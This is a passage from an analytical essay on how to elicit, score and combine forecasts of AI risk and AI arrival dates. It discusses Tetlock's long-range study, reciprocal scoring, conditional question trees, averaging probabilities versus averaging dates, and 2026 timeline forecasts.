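This answers the claim that policy can do without probabilities, but it doesn't make any particular probability trustworthy. Karger says nobody yet knows how to properly elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. He also accepts that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group recruited online, and easier to rely on analysts who describe how something might happen. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanations.

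A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises the more damaging objection that uncertainty about the risk also weakens their own advice. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. The reader asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore depends on where they place the burden of proof, because unreliable forecasts by themselves don't support either restricting AI or leaving it unrestricted.

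### Does averaging make unreliable numbers more reliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging helps, because most forecasters may share the same biases. An average keeps any error that everyone shares, and nobody can measure that error without resolved events to check the forecasts against. A large survey of AI researchers may have narrow error bars, but these describe uncertainty about the group's opinion, not about AI.

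Averaging can still remove the random part of the error, even over long periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last resolved in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after at least one test. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change or regions would break away.

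The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as yes. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists are people who had worked on the subject they were forecasting.

| Subject and horizon | Always forecast no change | Always forecast the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
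|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years they beat a rule that used the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb follows better-understood principles than breaking up a country.

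The average of enough forecasts was more accurate than both the typical individual forecast and the base rate at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, which tries to combine the different information each forecaster has, did best at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues think that specialised knowledge still helped at the shorter horizons, and that by 25 years most of the disagreement among forecasters was noise.

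These results show that some long-range forecasting is possible, but they don't cover probabilities as low as those people dispute about AI. Participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and to answer 0% if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%. About 65% of the answers were 0%. The sceptics' 0.1% and the domain experts' 3% would both have been recorded as 0%. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small and that a doubter could argue that the questions were easy and the period calm.

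Their question about nuclear war is a closer parallel. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and non-specialists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues say we can't know whether the risk was that high and the world was lucky, or a billion times lower.

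The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for a full century, 40% and 42%, so even someone who trusted the specialists because of their record would have learned little about which long-range forecast to use.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in the 2022 tournament into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the quarters' forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

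Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that domain experts forecast less well. But the two groups were almost equally accurate in the tournament, so its scores don't justify preferring either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study also beat well-educated generalists. Preferring the lower figure would therefore require some other argument, such as a reason to think that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

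Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions, but the participants were too similar in skill to show whether it is. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. A study of basketball players might similarly find little connection between height and scoring, because nearly all of them are tall.

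A correlation of zero could also hide real skill. Suppose the right forecast is 1%. The most accurate participants all say about 1%, while half of the least accurate say 0.1% and the other half say 10%. Accuracy then doesn't correlate with how worried participants are. To find this skill, we would have to check whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do, and even then their agreement might come from a shared mistake.

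The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts did not stand out, according to Karger and colleagues' peer-reviewed account of the tournament. Karger and colleagues think people look more for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of being proved wrong. But someone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive after 2040 would show the same pattern.

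### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

When nobody can wait for the outcome, researchers can use reciprocal scoring, as the 2022 tournament did. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person more the closer she comes to the other group's median. If she expects the others to work hard and judge well, her best guess about their answer is her best guess about the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

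The method worked well on questions that did resolve. In an experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks, some participants were paid for accuracy, some were paid for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say, and some had no such incentive. Both paid groups were more accurate than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that those who predicted the superforecasters were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than those paid for accuracy, and that they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. It also notes that predicting a separate panel of superforecasters isn't quite the same as having two groups predict each other.

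In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams reached similar rankings, which the researchers think look sensible in hindsight. The teams' agreement is weaker evidence than the experiment's results, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under different policies.

The score measures how well someone predicts opinion. It is a good guide to the truth only if the other forecasters' opinions are, and there are several ways for it to fail:

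- Everyone may settle on an easy answer. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing her answer alone.
- A forecaster may hide what she believes. If she thinks the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%, she earns most by saying 1%.
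- She may ignore evidence that only she has seen. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

They show that the easy answers disappear if everyone knows that at least one person will always work hard, the prize is large enough, and hard work leads everyone to the same answer. The last condition looks doubtful for AI, since the tournament's participants were still far apart after months of work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants now have an obvious number to copy, because the tournament's medians were published. Later forecasts could then converge without anyone having learned anything.

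In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, so they had no need to hide what they believed. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This is a reason to doubt their sense of what other people think, but it is only indirect evidence about their judgment of AI.

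In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the approach by having forecasters predict which questions and explanations other forecasters will find most useful. This could improve a debate even if nobody can ever check the probabilities.

### Questions that resolve early

Another substitute is to ask questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's long-run forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

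McCaslin and colleagues used these numbers to calculate how informative each question was, based on the size of the change and the chance of the event. For 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). One of the best asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

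That question's score was nine times as high but still small, at 3.55% of the maximum possible. The best question overall, about large numbers of deaths caused by AI by 2050, scored 6.34%. These low scores fit the results of the adversarial collaboration, where the best short-term questions would have closed only about one percentage point of the gap.

The method measures how people expect to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. Someone who says that a dangerous incident would triple her estimate may find reasons to dismiss the incident when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether people update as they said they would when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Even those who do will have shown only that they are consistent, and their starting estimates could still be far from the truth.

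Conditional forecasts can also mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives and that governments impose them when an epidemic is severe. She may therefore rightly forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one.

The same thing could happen with AI regulation. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or fairly safe, and strict rules would halve the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

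| | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Chance that governments impose rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves dangerous | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| AI proves fairly safe | 1% | 0.5% | 20% |

The forecast should then be 4.1% if governments impose rules and 2.8% if they don't. This makes the rules look harmful, although they halve the risk in both cases. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this by asking people to suppose that a policy starts immediately and nothing else changes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that this can work for AI. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody tries to deflect it, but companies make AI systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so there is no clear case in which nobody reduces the risk. The problem doesn't affect a question used only as a warning sign, since it can be informative without identifying a cause.

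A warning sign can help settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1. Neither result would show what the risk of extinction is unless the forecasters had also said in advance how each result would change their estimates of that risk.

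## How should forecasts of arrival dates be combined?

A forecast that some kind of AI will arrive "in 2032" is usually one point from a forecast that covers a wide range of dates. In August 2025, for example, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a combined median of July 2032. The forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before late November 2027, a 25% chance after December 2041, and a 1.4% chance after 2199.

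A full date forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates, including "never" if the event may not happen. We can pick a date and find the probability that the event will have happened by then, or pick a probability and find the date when the forecast reaches it. The date when it reaches 25% is the 25th percentile, and the date when it reaches 50% is the median.

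Each direction leads to a different average:

- **Averaging probabilities:** take each forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by a given date, average them, and repeat for every date. This is the linear pool again.
- **Averaging dates:** take each forecaster's date for a given percentile, average them, and repeat for every percentile. Statisticians call this averaging quantiles.

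*Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that, on a graph with dates on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, the first method averages the forecasters' curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally.

### Two forecasters who expect different decades

Suppose Olga is sure that a certain kind of AI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2031, and thinks every date in that range is equally likely. Pavel spreads his probability evenly between the start of 2045 and the start of 2055.

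Suppose Olga is sure that advanced AI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, with a median of 2029, and Pavel is sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055, with a median of 2050. One way to combine their forecasts is to average their dates at each percentile. The earliest dates average to 2036, the medians to the middle of 2039, and the latest dates to 2043. The combined forecast puts all its probability between 2036 and 2043, when neither of them thinks the AI could arrive. Averaging their probabilities instead puts half the probability between 2027 and 2031 and half between 2045 and 2055.

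| Chance of arrival by the start of | Olga | Pavel | Average of probabilities | Average of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 2031 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2040 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 57% |
| 2043 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 2050 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The choice of average matters to a government deciding whether to have safeguards ready by the start of 2030. The average of probabilities gives a 37.5% chance that the AI will arrive before then, which could justify a large effort. The average of dates gives no chance, so the work could wait until the mid-2030s, but the safeguards would then come years too late if Olga turned out to be right.

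The two averages also change differently as time passes. If the AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, Olga was wrong, and the average of probabilities becomes Pavel's forecast, with no arrival before 2045. The average of dates already gave no chance of an arrival by then, so someone relying on it would have no reason to change it. They would still expect the AI between 2036 and 2043, which Pavel, the only forecaster who could still be right, thinks is too soon.

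Both averages have the same mean date, the middle of 2039. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler report in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the two means match in general, and that averaging dates always gives the narrower spread. Here the standard deviation is 2.0 years for the average of dates and 10.7 years for the average of probabilities. The average of dates is even narrower than Pavel's own forecast, with its standard deviation of 2.9 years.

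The average of probabilities stays at exactly 50% from 2031 to 2045, so its median is very sensitive to the weights. The median is December 2030 if Olga gets 51% of the weight and March 2045 if she gets 49%. The same change in weight only lowers the probability of arrival by the start of 2030 from 38% to 37%. Reporting the median would therefore make a small change in the forecast look like a large one.

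### When averaging dates is better

Olga and Pavel seem to have different ideas of how AI will develop. Averaging dates makes more sense when forecasters share a model and differ only in their estimates of one of its parameters.

A model that the AI Futures Project used in August 2026 shows why. The group used it to predict when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the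 automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. If two forecasters disagreed only about the doubling time, averaging either their dates or their doubling times would give February 2028. Both are estimating the same quantity with some error, so the true value may well lie between their estimates.

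Averaging probabilities in such a case tends to give too wide a spread. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2032 and 2034, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of two years. Averaging their probabilities raises the standard deviation to 2.6 years, while averaging their dates leaves it at two. If each forecaster had already allowed for her own errors in reading the trend, the combined forecast should be narrower than any individual one, because some of the errors cancel. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that excessive spread is a general concern when averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasts. Averages of single probabilities lose confidence in the same way.

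Averaging dates also preserves the shape of the forecasts. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves that have different centres and widths. Averaging their probabilities produces a curve with two peaks, while averaging their quantiles, which are dates in an arrival forecast, produces another bell curve. Merging the peaks is helpful if they are an artefact of measurement, but harmful if they represent two different theories.

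The evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler tested both on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found that averaging quantiles did better whether the average of probabilities was overconfident or underconfident. But economists forecasting inflation work from much the same published data, so they are more like the three forecasters above than like Olga and Pavel.

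*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* finds less support for averaging quantiles in 49 studies where experts estimated uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average is statistically accurate. If the averages were well calibrated, we would expect two or three rejections. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and averaging quantiles keeps the combined range narrow. Averaging probabilities widens it when the experts disagree, which partly offsets their overconfidence.

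*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* proposes averaging the curves at an angle between vertical and horizontal. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each date, and finds it better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But the median can give a minority's forecast no influence at all. If a third forecaster agreed with Olga, the median would give a 100% chance of arrival by the start of 2031, regardless of Pavel's forecast.

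### What the current AI timelines refer to

People usually discuss forecasts of AI's arrival together as "timelines", although they concern different events and make different assumptions.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave two medians for the automated coder, mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. Until August, the group had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It then decided to forecast what would happen if AI were developed as fast as technically feasible.

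In November the group turned to a more advanced system, the superhuman AI researcher, which would be good enough that a company would be willing to rely on AI alone for its research. Lifland and colleagues report that all of the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to a statement the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

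The Metaculus question has a different target. Its conditions, listed in a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, include reliably passing a two-hour conversation test with human judges. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition is too strict in one way, because it requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, and too loose in another, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The median Metaculus forecast was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 on Metaculus's list of questions in late July.

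In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecast | Event | Assumption | Median |
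|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
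| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under this assumption, the experts give a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall median would be in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

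### Why the midpoint is not a forecast

Lifland's date of mid-2030 is for AI that masters programming, while the panel's 2050 is for AGI, which would have to master many other occupations too. The two dates don't conflict, just as p(doom) answers to different questions don't. Their midpoint, 2040, is not a forecast of either event.

Averaging can make sense when the forecasts are about the same event. The LEAP panel also forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate on METR's test. The median was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, and 2029 is a meaningful compromise. That date may still be too late. The three groups on the panel, including the public, expected that by the end of 2026 the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would take people between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model reached 3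 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

Differing definitions explain only part of the large gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the LEAP panel's. The project also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI, which would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. This is fairly close to the panel's definition of AGI, although it requires more skill and sets no limit on cost. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

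Timing may explain part of this gap, because the panel answered months before METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate was the largest single influence on the November forecasts. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much the panel should change its forecasts in response.

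If both groups forecast the same event and kept roughly these probabilities, they would resemble Olga and Pavel. If one group gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, the average would be 25% even if the other gave 0%. Averaging their medians, one near 2028 and the other in the 2050s, would give a date in the early 2040s, and anyone planning for 2030 might conclude that the matter could wait.

The AI Futures Project combines its own methods by averaging probabilities. In August it made three forecasts of when the automated coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizon, and took a weighted mixture of them. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the estimates for all three, and less than three months later METR's report surprised the group. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress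 by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. A mixture can still be too narrow when one person's judgments enter every method.

### What a published summary should keep

A published forecast should state the event, any assumptions, and the probability of arrival by several fixed years. Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, did this for the automated coder in August. He gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He had lowered these from the model's estimates of 70% and nearly 90% because the model might have left something out. A reader planning for 2030 can use the 60% figure directly, whereas a median alone wouldn't tell her the probability of arrival by then.

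A summary should also show how the question was asked, since AI researchers' dates shifted by many years depending on whether a survey asked for years or for probabilities. If the event may never happen, the summary should include the probability that it never does beside the dates, as the LEAP results do.

A range of dates can show how unsure a typical forecaster is, how much forecasters disagree, or both. Among the LEAP experts, uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally.

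Even a range that includes both clusters of forecasts can hide the gap between them. The average of Olga's and Pavel's probabilities has a 25th percentile of 2029 and a 75th percentile of 2050. A panel whose members were all equally unsure, and most of whom considered 2040 a likely date, could have the same percentiles. A chart of the individual forecasts would show readers whether there are two opposing views, whose reasons they should compare, or one view that everyone holds with little confidence.
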